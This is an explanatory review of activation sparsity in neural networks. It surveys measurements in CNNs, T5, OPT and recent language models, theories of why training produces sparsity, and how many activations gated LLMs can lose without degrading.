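In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) counted zeros throughout training because they wanted to save memory by compressing activations. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the active fraction of the first convolutional layer stayed within two percentage points of 50%. In the other layers, it dropped steeply at the start, while the network was improving fastest, then partly recovered. Rhu and colleagues think the network first learns which image features it can ignore, and later picks up useful ones it had neglected.

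In AlexNet, 49.4% of activations were zero when each layer was weighted by its size. Across six convolutional networks, the average throughout training was 62%, with a maximum of 93%. Layers near the output were generally sparser than earlier ones, as in VGG-16. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reports a similar range, with about 50% to 95% of ReLU outputs equal to zero.

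The fraction of active units also depends on whether one counts before or after pooling. Convolutional networks often include pooling layers, many of which keep only the largest activation in each small window, so the output is zero only if every activation in the window is zero. If half of the activations were zero, independently of one another, two-by-two pooling would leave only one output in sixteen at zero.

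### A recurrent language model

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a state forward. Rhu and colleagues expected their compression method to work less well on LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network, because their activation functions are smooth curves that don't set a whole range of inputs to zero.

Saphra and Lopez studied an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained on Wikipedia. They measured the correlation between word frequency and the ratio L2/L1, which is higher when activations are more concentrated. Early in training, common input words became linked to more concentrated activations in the lower recurrent layer. The upper layer's activations were not linked in this way to the frequency of the words the model had to predict. However, the gradients, which show how a change in each activation would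 affect the model's error, became more concentrated when those words were common.

The study shows that sparsity can vary with the input in a network with no exact zeros and no sparsity penalty. But a correlation doesn't show how many of the 200 units matter for a typical word, so the result can't be compared with the counts from ReLU networks.

### The "lazy neuron" measurements

Li and colleagues found far lower active fractions in transformers, again without any sparsity penalty. Their main example was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. They trained it with ReLU units to fill in missing stretches of web text. About half of the hidden units in its MLP layers were active at the start of training. By the end, the average had fallen to 2.7%, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. Each layer has 3,072 hidden units,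 so about 83 were active on average per token.

ViT-B/16, an image transformer that treats image patches as tokens, had an active fraction of 6.3%, or about 194 units per layer. In both models, the first few and last few layers were denser than those in between. The convolutional networks instead tended to become sparser towards the output.

T5 was almost equally sparse on its training text and on text it had not seen. Training the image model on about a tenth as many images made little difference to its sparsity. Two sizes of BERT, an earlier language model, also had fewer than 10% of their units active when trained with ReLU. Larger models tended to have a smaller fraction of their units active.

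Other architectures were denser. In every layer of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two widely used convolutional networks, more than 10% of activations were above zero. MLP-Mixer, an image model, replaces attention with MLP layers that mix information between patches. More than half of the units in those layers were active. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the layers have only 384 units. The model's other MLP layers were much sparser, and the first four closely matched those of ViT-B/16.

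Different tokens activate different units, so the 2.7% average does not come from the same 83 units being active on every token. Li and colleagues recorded how often each unit in the first encoder layer of an already trained T5-Base was active over 409,600 tokens. A few units were active about half of the time, but around 93.5% were active on less than 10% of tokens. No unit was dead, meaning never active, and the least active unit was active on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four tokens. The other layers showed a similar pattern.

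### Dead and rare neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters from OPT, Meta's family of ReLU language models. They used more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, mathematics, computer code, legal texts and other material. In some layers of the largest of these models, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. Larger models generally had more of these dead neurons, and their remaining neurons activated less often.

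The dead neurons, which never activated, were all in the first half of each network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often.

Li and colleagues found no dead neurons, probably because of the model they studied. T5-Base is much smaller than the largest OPT models that Voita and colleagues studied, and it has a different architecture and training task. Sample size can't explain the difference, because Voita and colleagues used about 50 times as many tokens. This gave each neuron more chances to activate and should have reduced the number that seemed dead.

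Some apparently dead neurons may just activate extremely rarely. A neuron that activates at random on an average of one token in 20 million has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 20 million tokens, but it would activate about 9,000 times in OPT's 180 billion training tokens. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they count as dead might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

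To find out what the rarely active neurons respond to, the researchers looked for token detectors. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it activated at least 95% of the time when one of up to five particular tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of a single word. For example, a neuron in layer 5 detected "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

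When this neuron activates, it makes words such as "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token and "weather" less likely. More than 80% of the token detectors likewise made the tokens that triggered them less likely to come next. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing information about the current word once it needs to predict the next one. Detectors in different layers mostly covered different tokens. In the largest model, no layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together covered over 10,000.

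The activation of other neurons depended more on a token's position in the text than on its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were each active only in certain ranges of positions, and together they covered every position up to the maximum of 2,048. The density of such a neuron depends on the length of the texts in the sample. A neuron that responds only after position 1,000 would seem dead in a sample of short texts.

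Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple patterns such as individual words. There are few enough of these that a large model can have a separate neuron for many of them, with neurons left over. Later layers would have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron would help represent several and would be active more often. This explanation fits the measurements, but they didn't test it by counting concepts.

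Unlike the other models, the OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons, and its neurons weren't specialised for a few tokens. Voita and colleagues attribute the difference to the normalisation step, which this model applies after each attention and MLP layer and the others apply before. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single model, and confirming it would require comparing two models that differ only in where they apply normalisation.

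### Measurements from 2026

Most recent language models use smooth activation functions, but a few use the squared ReLU, which returns z² when z is positive and zero otherwise. Squaring doesn't change which units are zero, so active units can be counted the same way as with ordinary ReLU. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many units are active in two such models, to compress their activations during training.

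The larger one, Nemotron-H-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia with 24 MLP layers of 21,504 hidden units each, plus a few attention layers and many Mamba layers. Over about a million tokens of web text, 92.73% of the hidden activations were zero, so an average of about 1,560 units per layer were active on each token. The share of zeros hardly varied between texts, and was 91.76% in the densest of 256 sequences. The active fraction varied more between layers, ranging from 2.8% to 13.5% among the seven for which Zhu and colleagues list values. The densest of these was near the middle of the network.

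They counted zeros after squaring the activations, which can round an extremely small activation to zero. In their number format, this happens only to activations below roughly 10⁻¹⁹, so it is unlikely to have affected the result noticeably.

The other model was Modded-NanoGPT, a transformer with 162 million parameters that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves. They measured its activations every 300 steps on about four million tokens. The share of zeros rose rapidly from about 50% at the start to 82%, leaving 18% of the units active. That is nearly seven times the active fraction of T5-Base, a model of similar size.

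### Why the figures are hard to compare

| Network | Average active fraction | Sparsest and densest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers of 2011, with a sparsity penalty | 17–32% | – |
| AlexNet | 51% | – |
| VGG-16 | 36% | 7% and 69% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.3% | – |
| T5-Base | 2.7% | 1.1% and 12.0% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 7.3% | 2.8% and 13.5%, of seven listed |
| Modded-NanoGPT | 18% | – |

The averages in this table don't all weight layers the same way. The VGG-16 figure gives equal weight to each of the 15 layers that Hu and colleagues measured, while the AlexNet figure gives more weight to layers with more activations. The choice matters a lot in convolutional networks because their early layers are both the largest and the densest. For VGG-16 at its usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, weighting layers by their number of activations raises the active fraction from 36% to 53%, which is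 about the same as AlexNet's. Both methods give the same average for T5-Base and Nemotron-H-8B because each model's MLP layers all have the same width.

Dead neurons also make sparsity figures hard to compare. Li and colleagues averaged over all the units in a layer, while Voita and colleagues excluded dead neurons when plotting how often neurons activated. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and 3% of all its neurons are active on a typical token, the remaining neurons are active 10% of the time on average.

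The active fraction also doesn't show how many units are active. Nemotron-H-8B has less than three times the active fraction of T5-Base, but about 19 times as many active units per layer, because its layers are seven times as wide. How much sparser T5-Base is therefore depends on whether one cares about the share of computation that could be skipped or the number of units an explanation would have to cover.

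Measured density also depends on the choice of inputs. Voita and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-text token from their search for token detectors because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Including it could increase the measured density of a rarely active neuron several times over, but would barely affect the average for a layer.

Comparisons between models are most informative when the same researchers measured them in the same way. Li and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 were sparser, but in the table Nemotron-H-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is denser than T5-Base, with 220 million. These two models also differ in architecture, activation function, training data and the text used for measurement, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size.

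## Why does training make activations sparse, and what changes the amount?

Training usually leaves a ReLU network with far fewer active units than it started with, even when nothing in the training objective rewards sparsity. Li and colleagues tested three possible causes: the labels, the structure of natural data, and the ability of large networks to memorise a limited training set. They removed one cause at a time from the training data of ViT, the image transformer with an average active fraction of 6.3%.

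### Labels, data and memorisation

Activations stay sparse even when a network is trained on random labels, which suggests that sparsity doesn't depend on meaningful classes that let the network represent each image with a few units. Li and colleagues replaced 50%, 70% or all of the image labels with random ones. Up to 70%, the active fraction fell as the share of random labels rose. With entirely random labels, the first five layers became sparser than with the original labels and the other seven became denser, but the active fraction stayed below 10% in every layer.

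Natural images also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, so they might have a compact description regardless of their labels. If this structure caused the sparsity, images made of random pixels should produce dense activations. With such images, the first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but again fewer than 10% of the activations in every layer were nonzero.

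The third possible explanation was that a network with excess capacity leaves most of its units inactive. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained the network on random images with random labels, never repeating a pair. Some middle layers became considerably denser, with nearly 10% to 20% of units active, still far below the initial 50%.

All three factors affect the amount of sparsity, but none is necessary for it. The third test is the least convincing, because sparsity in a network that has learned nothing may have a different cause from sparsity in a useful one. Random labels on fresh images leave nothing to learn, so the best a network can do is make the same prediction for every image, which it can do by switching off its hidden units. When Li and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on this kind of data, the active fraction fell almost to zero.

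The effect of capacity can also reverse in the small networks. On a fixed set of random images, the active fraction peaked near the width at which a network could just begin to memorise the set, and both narrower and wider networks were sparser.

### The push at the start of training

Li and colleagues suggest that sparsity comes from the training process itself. Their argument concerns the last hidden layer of a ReLU network, whose output is f = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … , where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and vᵢ its output weights. Let y be the target and let the loss be half the squared distance between f and y. For an active unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is

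(f − y)·vᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ) − y·vᵢ

Before training, the output weights are random, average zero, and don't depend on each other or on the target, so the second and third terms average to zero over draws of the weights. The first term is positive, so the average gradient is positive. Training moves against the gradient, which lowers the activation.

For example, take a single unit with activation 1, a target of 1, and an output weight that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the weight is 1, the output is already correct and the gradient with respect to the activation is 0. If the weight is −1, the gradient is 2. The average gradient is 1, so making the unit less active lowers the loss on average. An untrained unit mostly adds noise to the output, and lowering its activation reduces that noise. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers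 and language models.

The proof covers only the last hidden layer and only the first training step, because after that the weights depend on the targets. It also shows only that training pushes activations toward sparsity, not how sparse they become, so it doesn't explain why T5-Base ends up with 2.7% of its units active rather than 20% or none.

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to every hidden layer. For a given input, each later ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum or blocks it, so the later layers together act as a single matrix. Its columns are no longer independent, but their average dot products are zero or positive, which can strengthen the push toward sparsity but not weaken it.

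They also describe how the push reinforces itself. The gradient for a weight is the gradient for the unit's weighted sum multiplied by the input to that weight. After a ReLU layer these inputs are never negative, so the weights drift downwards, which lowers the weighted sums further. In a five-layer test network, the first layer's weights, which multiply raw data that can be negative, didn't drift. The other layers' weights did, even when the network's inputs and targets were random numbers. Most of the drift happened in the first iterations, which fits the steep early drop in active units that Rhu and colleagues saw in AlexNet.

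Results with other activation functions also support the argument. For a function σ, the same calculation gives an average gradient proportional to σ(z)σ′(z), where z is the weighted sum and σ′ is the slope of σ. This product is always positive for the logistic function, so training pushes every z down. For tanh, the product has the same sign as z, so training pushes z towards zero from both sides. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with different functions, the weighted sums shifted below zero with ReLU, GELU and the logistic function, but not with tanh. The tanh model was not sparse and was less accurate.

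The evidence on batch normalisation is less consistent. This step subtracts each unit's average weighted sum over a batch of inputs, so it should cancel the drift. Shvetsov and colleagues found that typically 60% to 80% of weighted sums were negative after training, except in a convolutional network with batch normalisation. Yet when Li and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a similar network, its sparsity hardly changed in most layers. If drift were the main cause of sparsity in that network, removing batch normalisation should have made it much sparser.

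### Large steps and flat minima

Noise in the gradient may also make activations sparser after the first steps of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every update is noisy. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) observed that with large steps the weights can jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so the loss stops falling for a while. During this time, the noise gradually moves the network towards sparser solutions. The longer the large steps kept the loss high, the sparser the representations became.

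The theoretical support comes from very simple models. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves its result for two-layer diagonal networks and conjectures that it extends to general deep networks. In a diagonal network, each input coordinate has its own pair of weights and doesn't mix with the others before the final sum. Sparsity here means that the network ignores most coordinates, the same ones on every input, which is more like having dead units than having different units active on different inputs.

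Some evidence suggests that step size also affects sparsity beyond these models. The two-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained were sparser with larger learning rates, which set the step size. But sparsity doesn't require plain SGD, since convolutional networks trained with Adam were at least as sparse as those trained with SGD.

Training may also make activations sparse because SGD noise tends to drive networks out of sharp minima and into flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A ReLU unit whose pre-activation is well below zero contributes to flatness, because a small change to its input weights doesn't change its output. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes sparsity as a necessary step towards robustness against small, deliberately harmful changes to a network's hidden activations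 and weights. For a well-trained network, this robustness is approximately the same as flatness.

Peng and colleagues turn the idea into an equation for deep networks. In simplified form, let x be the input to an MLP layer and g the size of the gradient with respect to each activation, taken to be the same for all units. The gradient for an active unit's input weights then has squared length g²‖x‖², and the gradient for an inactive unit's is zero. Adding these up gives

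number of active units = (sum of squared weight gradients) / (g²‖x‖²)

The numerator is closely related to the sharpness of the minimum. In the full equation, the numerator is a weighted sum of sharpness measures for several losses. The full equation applies to ReLU layers at any depth and any stage of training.

This proof is more general than the others, but its equation holds for dense networks as well as sparse ones. Whether training makes a network sparse depends on how the ratio changes, which Peng and colleagues had to measure. They found that the ratio falls because its denominator grows faster than its numerator. The fall therefore comes from larger inputs and gradients, and a flatter minimum alone would not explain it well.

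They also changed the architecture to lower the ratio by adding noise-inducing bias vectors, keeping the inputs to MLP layers large and using a new activation function. Sparsity after training improved by at least 36% relative to ordinary transformers. This supports the equation as a practical guide, although the new activation function could also affect sparsity in other ways.

These accounts are compatible, since the initial push could silence many units at random and noise could later favour solutions that keep most of them silent. But nobody has derived the fraction of active units in a real transformer from any of these accounts.

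### Width and depth

Li and colleagues varied the depth and width of T5 separately. In a 32-layer model, many middle layers had less than 1% of their units active, while every layer of the shallower models had more than 1% active. Widening the MLP layers lowered the *fraction* of active units but raised their *number*. This fits neither a fixed number of active units per layer nor a fixed chance of each unit being active.

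*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied gated language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers varied the width-depth ratio, the width of the residual stream divided by the number of layers. In the smallest ReLU model, the active fraction rose linearly with this ratio up to about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. Deeper, narrower models were therefore sparser, but the narrowest had a noticeably higher loss.

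Model size hardly affected sparsity when Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth roughly constant. The active fraction they extrapolated to unlimited training data rose from 6.1% in the smallest ReLU model to 7.8% in the largest, and was 6.5% in a later 2.4-billion-parameter model. This seems to contradict the finding that larger T5 models are sparser. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues changed one dimension at a time and trained for a fixed number of steps, while Luo and colleagues scaled width and depth together and estimated the active fraction for unlimited data.

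### Training data and activation function

Luo and colleagues count a neuron as inactive if they can skip it without much effect, even if its activation is nonzero. In each layer they skip the neurons that contribute least, allowing the same relative error in every layer's output, and they increase that error until perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rises by 1%. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this gave an active fraction 61% lower than a count of nonzero activations. At that ratio, an active fraction of 7% by their measure would be about 18% by a count of nonzero activations.

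The measure also works for SiLU, which allowed a direct comparison. With D as the amount of training data in billions of tokens, the curves that fitted best were

ReLU: active fraction = exp(−cDᵅ + b) + A₀

SiLU: active fraction = −c/Dᵅ + A₀

In both, A₀ is the limit with unlimited data, and c and α are positive. The ReLU curve therefore falls towards its limit, while the SiLU curve rises. For the models with 1.2 billion parameters, the fitted values are α = 1.33, b = −3.89 and c = 0.0009 for ReLU, and α = 0.967 and c = 0.538 for SiLU. They give the following active fractions:

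| Training data | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 9.8% | 32.4% |
| 100 billion tokens | 9.2% | 37.6% |
| Unlimited | 7.8% | 38.2% |

The two kinds of model learned from the same text and performed about equally well on language tasks, so the text alone can't determine how many units a model uses. The activation function changed that number by roughly a factor of five in the limit, and it reversed the effect of more data.

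### Penalising activity

Penalizing activity during training can make activations sparser than ordinary training does. Li and colleagues trained ViT on a smaller image dataset with a penalty on the L1 norm of its activations. A moderate penalty reduced the active fraction from 5.7% to 3.3% and accuracy only from 74.9% to 74.6%. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the active fraction to 1.6% and accuracy to 73.2%.

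In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated ReLU models on up to 42 billion tokens of web text. They added a penalty to the loss equal to a small coefficient times the average absolute value of the hidden activations. The table shows their results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units in each of its 28 layers. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge.

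| Training | Average active units per layer | Active fraction | Accuracy | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 100% | 47.1% | 2.240 |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 16% | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| ReLU, coefficient 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 0.5% | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| The same, reviving dead neurons | 29 | 0.5% | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| ReLU, late penalty, coefficient 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 1.9% | 45.9% | 2.293 |

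The penalty removed 97% of the remaining activity and barely reduced accuracy. But the loss rose by 0.042, which is an increase in perplexity of about 4%, four times what Luo and colleagues allow. The accuracy tests may be too coarse to detect this. On one of them, which has five answer options per question, models of every size scored around 20% with or without the penalty, no better than guessing.

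A slightly stronger penalty (a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵) reduced accuracy to 44.8%, 1.5 points below the model without a penalty. These figures come from a table by Cetin and colleagues, although they write that there was essentially no drop up to that coefficient. At 10⁻⁴, less than one unit per layer was active on average, but a few tokens still activated several hundred.

With the recommended coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 30% of the neurons were dead, meaning they didn't activate once in a training step of about a million tokens. To revive them, Cetin and colleagues moved the dead neurons' weights partway back towards random values after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons without changing the average number of active neurons, so the extreme sparsity doesn't depend on a large share of the layer being permanently switched off.

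The timing of the penalty mattered more. In the runs with a constant penalty, sparsity settled after about 1,000 of 30,000 steps. In another run, the researchers trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then phased one in. Even with a coefficient 15 times higher, 108 units per layer stayed active instead of 29. This fits the theories in which the first steps are decisive, and suggests that training can't easily deactivate units the network already uses.

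### Which tokens activate the most units

In the penalised model, the number of active units varied widely between tokens, and a layer's maximum was often more than ten times its average. The common tokens with the fewest active units were mostly pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The token that follows these is easy to predict. The common tokens with the most active units included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring". The first few tokens of a text also activated many more units than later ones, perhaps because the model had little context.

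Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates its computation on informative tokens. The pattern is plausible, but the lists contain only the six tokens at each extreme.

The layers differed too. Unlike in T5, the first two were the least active, and activity peaked around layer 6.

### How much activity does a model need?

Cetin and colleagues made their models larger by adding layers of the same width. The average number of active units per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model, which had 8 layers, to 24 in the largest, which had 38. But the total per token rose from about 310 to about 910 because there were more layers.

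Other experiments found that networks tolerate much less sparsity. When Shvetsov and colleagues forced four small networks to different levels of sparsity, performance was nearly flat up to about 70% zeros and then dropped sharply. Their fitted curve for performance relative to the best result is 0.978 − 0.635s¹⁶·⁷², where s is the share of zeros, which gives 0.98 at 70% and 0.87 at 90%. The 70% threshold can't be general, because T5-Base works well with 97% zeros. It may reflect the small size of the networks or the way the researchers imposed the zeros.

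It also matters which vector has to be sparse. In *Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), language models keep only the largest entries of the input to every weight matrix, including those that read from the residual stream. During training, gradients pass through this step as if it had removed nothing, because otherwise they almost vanish in the early layers. These models matched dense ones at about 40% sparsity. For a model with N parameters and a share S of zeros, Wang and colleagues fitted the loss as

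L(N, S) = 1.86 + (0.01 + 1.89 exp(0.05/(1 − S))) / N⁰·¹

By this formula, the part of the loss that depends on model size is about 3% higher at 40% sparsity than in a dense model, and 57% higher at 90%. The contrast with MLP layers makes sense because the residual stream has no built-in axes. Training gives a ReLU layer units that can be irrelevant to a given token, but there is no similar reason for most coordinates of the stream to be unnecessary.

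Retraining can also let a model use far fewer hidden units per token than it originally did, with little loss of accuracy. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) restricted pretrained LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which use SwiGLU, to the 15% to 25% of hidden units with the largest gate values on each token. After retraining on about 30 billion tokens, the models' average accuracy was 0.2 to 2.7 points below that of the originals.

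Before retraining, choosing units by their gate values worked badly, because a unit with a small gate value can still have a large output if its other weighted sum is large. In the 3-billion-parameter model at 75% sparsity, choosing by the gate was initially 12.9 points less accurate than choosing by the other sum. Retraining adapted the models to work without units that were previously necessary. This eliminated the gap, and at 85% sparsity the gate became the better choice.

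## How sparse are language models whose units are never exactly zero?

Most current language models have gated MLP layers with SiLU or GELU, so counting zeros would give an active fraction of practically 100%. Researchers instead measure how many activations they can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse.

A gated layer offers four vectors from which to remove entries. With σ for the activation function and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, they are

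Input: x

Gate: g = σ(W₁x)

Up-projection: u = W₂x

Intermediate: i = g ⊙ u

The layer's output is W₃i, where i is the intermediate vector and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are weight matrices. The input is the residual stream vector after normalisation. In LLaMA3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the input has 4,096 entries, while the gate, up-projection and intermediate vectors each have 14,336. Each entry of the intermediate vector is the activation of one hidden unit, calculated by multiplying its gate value by its up-projection value. For example, a gate value of 0.05 and an up-projection value of 8 give an activation of 0.4, but a gate value of 2 and an up-projection value of 0.01 give only 0.02.

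### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues removed activations with a top-p rule, which keeps just enough of a vector's largest entries to hold a share p of its L1 norm and sets the rest to zero. For a given p, the rule removes more entries from a vector whose norm is concentrated in a few entries than from one whose norm is spread evenly.

Each run applied the rule to one kind of vector, with the same p in every layer, and gave an average share of zeros and an accuracy. The runs covered a range of values of p. The critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. The procedure requires no retraining and no data for setting thresholds.

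The researchers tested thirteen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from three families: Google's Gemma3, Meta's LLaMA3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They averaged accuracy over nine tasks. Three are sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ). The others test physical common sense (PIQA), yes/no questions (BoolQ), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), predicting the last word of a passage (Lambada) and trivia (TriviaQA).

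| Model | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Intermediate | Intermediate, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 29% | 23% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51% | 53% | 42% | 74% | 84% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 37% | 28% | 31% | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 40% | 43% | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 37% | 43% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54% | 40% | 52% | 66% | 69% |

In all thirteen models, more values could be removed from the intermediate vector than from any other. In most of them, no more could be removed from the gate than from the input, even though the gate's activation function shrinks negative values towards zero. Smooth activation functions evidently don't separate dispensable units from the rest the way ReLU does.

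Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity. In the Gemma3 family, the intermediate figure rose from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 59% at 4 billion, 69% at 12 billion and 74% at 27 billion. The effective rank of the activations, relative to their width, also fell with size. But Qwen2.5-3B reached 71%, higher than the 66% of the 32-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this may be because width and depth grow unevenly across the Qwen family. Noise could also contribute, because the instruction-tuned version of the 3B model, which was trained further to follow requests, reached only 60%, the same as the 7B model.

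Instruction tuning raised the intermediate figure by about ten points in Gemma3-27B and LLaMA3.1-8B. The figure fell in four of the six Qwen2.5 models in Szatkowski and colleagues' table, although they describe the differences as consistent across architectures.

A larger model can need more hidden units than a smaller one even when it needs a smaller share of them. At critical sparsity, Gemma3-27B keeps 26% of its 21,504 units per layer, or about 5,600, while Gemma3-1B keeps half of its 6,912, or about 3,400. Both counts are more than twice the 1,560 units active in a typical layer of Nemotron-H-8B, a ReLU-type model. The Gemma3 results fit better with those of Luo and colleagues, who found that SiLU models with 1.2 billion parameters needed about 38% of their neurons to limit the rise in perplexity to 1%.

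### Tasks, experts and diffusion models

Critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks. Models tended to tolerate more removal on tasks where they were more accurate, but there was no clear pattern. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore doubt that thresholds set on one dataset will work on others.

Accuracy can also fall for incidental reasons. Removing activations from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B made it write longer answers on a test of general knowledge, and more of them ran into the length limit. Its score on that test fell more sharply than the ordinary version's, though it was slightly more robust on mathematics problems.

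Many large models are mixtures of experts, which replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones and send each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so it skips about 94% of a layer's hidden units. Szatkowski and colleagues found that about the same share of units could be removed from the experts as from ordinary MLP layers. Averaged over experts, this share hardly changed from task to task, unlike in the other models. If half of the units in the eight chosen experts were dispensable, only about 3% of the layer's hidden units would be needed for each token. Most of that sparsity comes from the designers' decision to use only eight experts.

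Szatkowski and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which produces a whole text at once and refines it over many steps. Its intermediate critical sparsity averaged 68% over ten tasks, ranging from 51% on WinoGrande to 83% on PIQA. They contrast this with lower figures for LLaMA models, which come from a different set of tasks. On three tasks run on both LLaDA-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B, LLaDA's figure was only slightly higher. In a coding task, they could remove about 80% of the activations at every step, but the set of units they kept changed substantially during generation.

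### Does removable mean inactive?

A model can tolerate the loss of many activations even if none of them is close to inactive. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, give formulas for how much of a vector's squared length survives when one removes the smallest entries. Let s be the share removed. For entries with a normal distribution,

share kept = 1 − s + 2zφ(z)

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the cutoff, in standard deviations, below which a share s of the absolute values lie. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails,

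share kept = ½(1 − s)(a² + 2a + 2), with a = −ln(1 − s)

| Entries removed | Squared length lost, normal | Squared length lost, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 21.7% | 12.1% |

Removing the 30% of entries that are smallest in magnitude from a completely dense vector with normally distributed entries reduces its squared length by only 1.5%. Such a small error might well have little effect on a model's output, even if its activations aren't sparse in any useful sense.

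Liu and colleagues plotted the distributions of activations in several layers of Qwen3-8B. The inputs to the MLP layers were roughly normal, and the intermediate activations were closer to a Laplace distribution. This explains why the model tolerates the removal of more intermediate activations than inputs. But the values in a Laplace distribution vary continuously in size, with many near zero, so there is no separate group of inactive units. On the Treves-Rolls measure, where lower means sparser, a Laplace distribution scores 0.5, compared with 0.64 for a normal distribution and 0.03 for a layer in which 3% of the units are equally active and the rest are silent. The intermediate activations are therefore more concentrated than the inputs, but much less so than those of a typical ReLU transformer.

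The 99% cutoff is also a choice, and critical sparsity is sensitive to it. In *RoShift*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) removed activations from both the attention and MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With their method, the model kept 97.5% of its accuracy at 40% sparsity, 96.2% at 50% and 91.7% at 60%. Its critical sparsity would therefore be below 40% with a 99% cutoff and above 50% with a 95% cutoff.

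Sparsity looks more harmful when measured by perplexity than by accuracy. In *ActTail*, Hou, Song and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest inputs to every weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers of LLaMA2-7B. When they removed the same share from every matrix, perplexity rose from 5.11 to 5.94 at 60% sparsity, 9.35 at 70% and 36.37 at 80%. The increase at 60% sparsity is 16%, far more than the 1% that Luo and colleagues allowed. Hou and colleagues then varied the share between matrices, according to a statistic of each matrix's weights. This lowered perplexity at 80% sparsity to 28.43, which is still far too high for the model to be useful.

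### Higher levels without retraining

Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because they used one simple rule for every layer and model. More elaborate methods reach higher sparsity in some models. Liu and colleagues first ran an idealised test in which they computed the whole intermediate vector and kept only its largest entries. Removing 70% of the entries raised perplexity by less than 3% in most models.

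This test saves little computation, because it requires computing the gate and up-projection of every unit. In their practical method, Liu and colleagues use a rough, low-precision copy of the weights to predict which units will have large activations, then compute only those units exactly. One setting removed about 70% of the hidden units, but they call it 50% sparsity because they count the computation saved, minus the computation used for the prediction.

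Ten models kept between 95% and 100% of their average score on six tasks in this setting. Llama3-8B scored 70.1, the same as before, and Gemma3-12B fell from 77.9 to 77.5. The other eight models fell below the 99% cutoff. The Gemma3-12B result agrees with the critical sparsity of 69% that Szatkowski and colleagues found. For Llama, 70% is much higher than their 52%, though they tested the slightly newer LLaMA3.1-8B on different tasks. Liu and colleagues also left prompt processing intact on one task, a set of mathematics problems, which may have helped.

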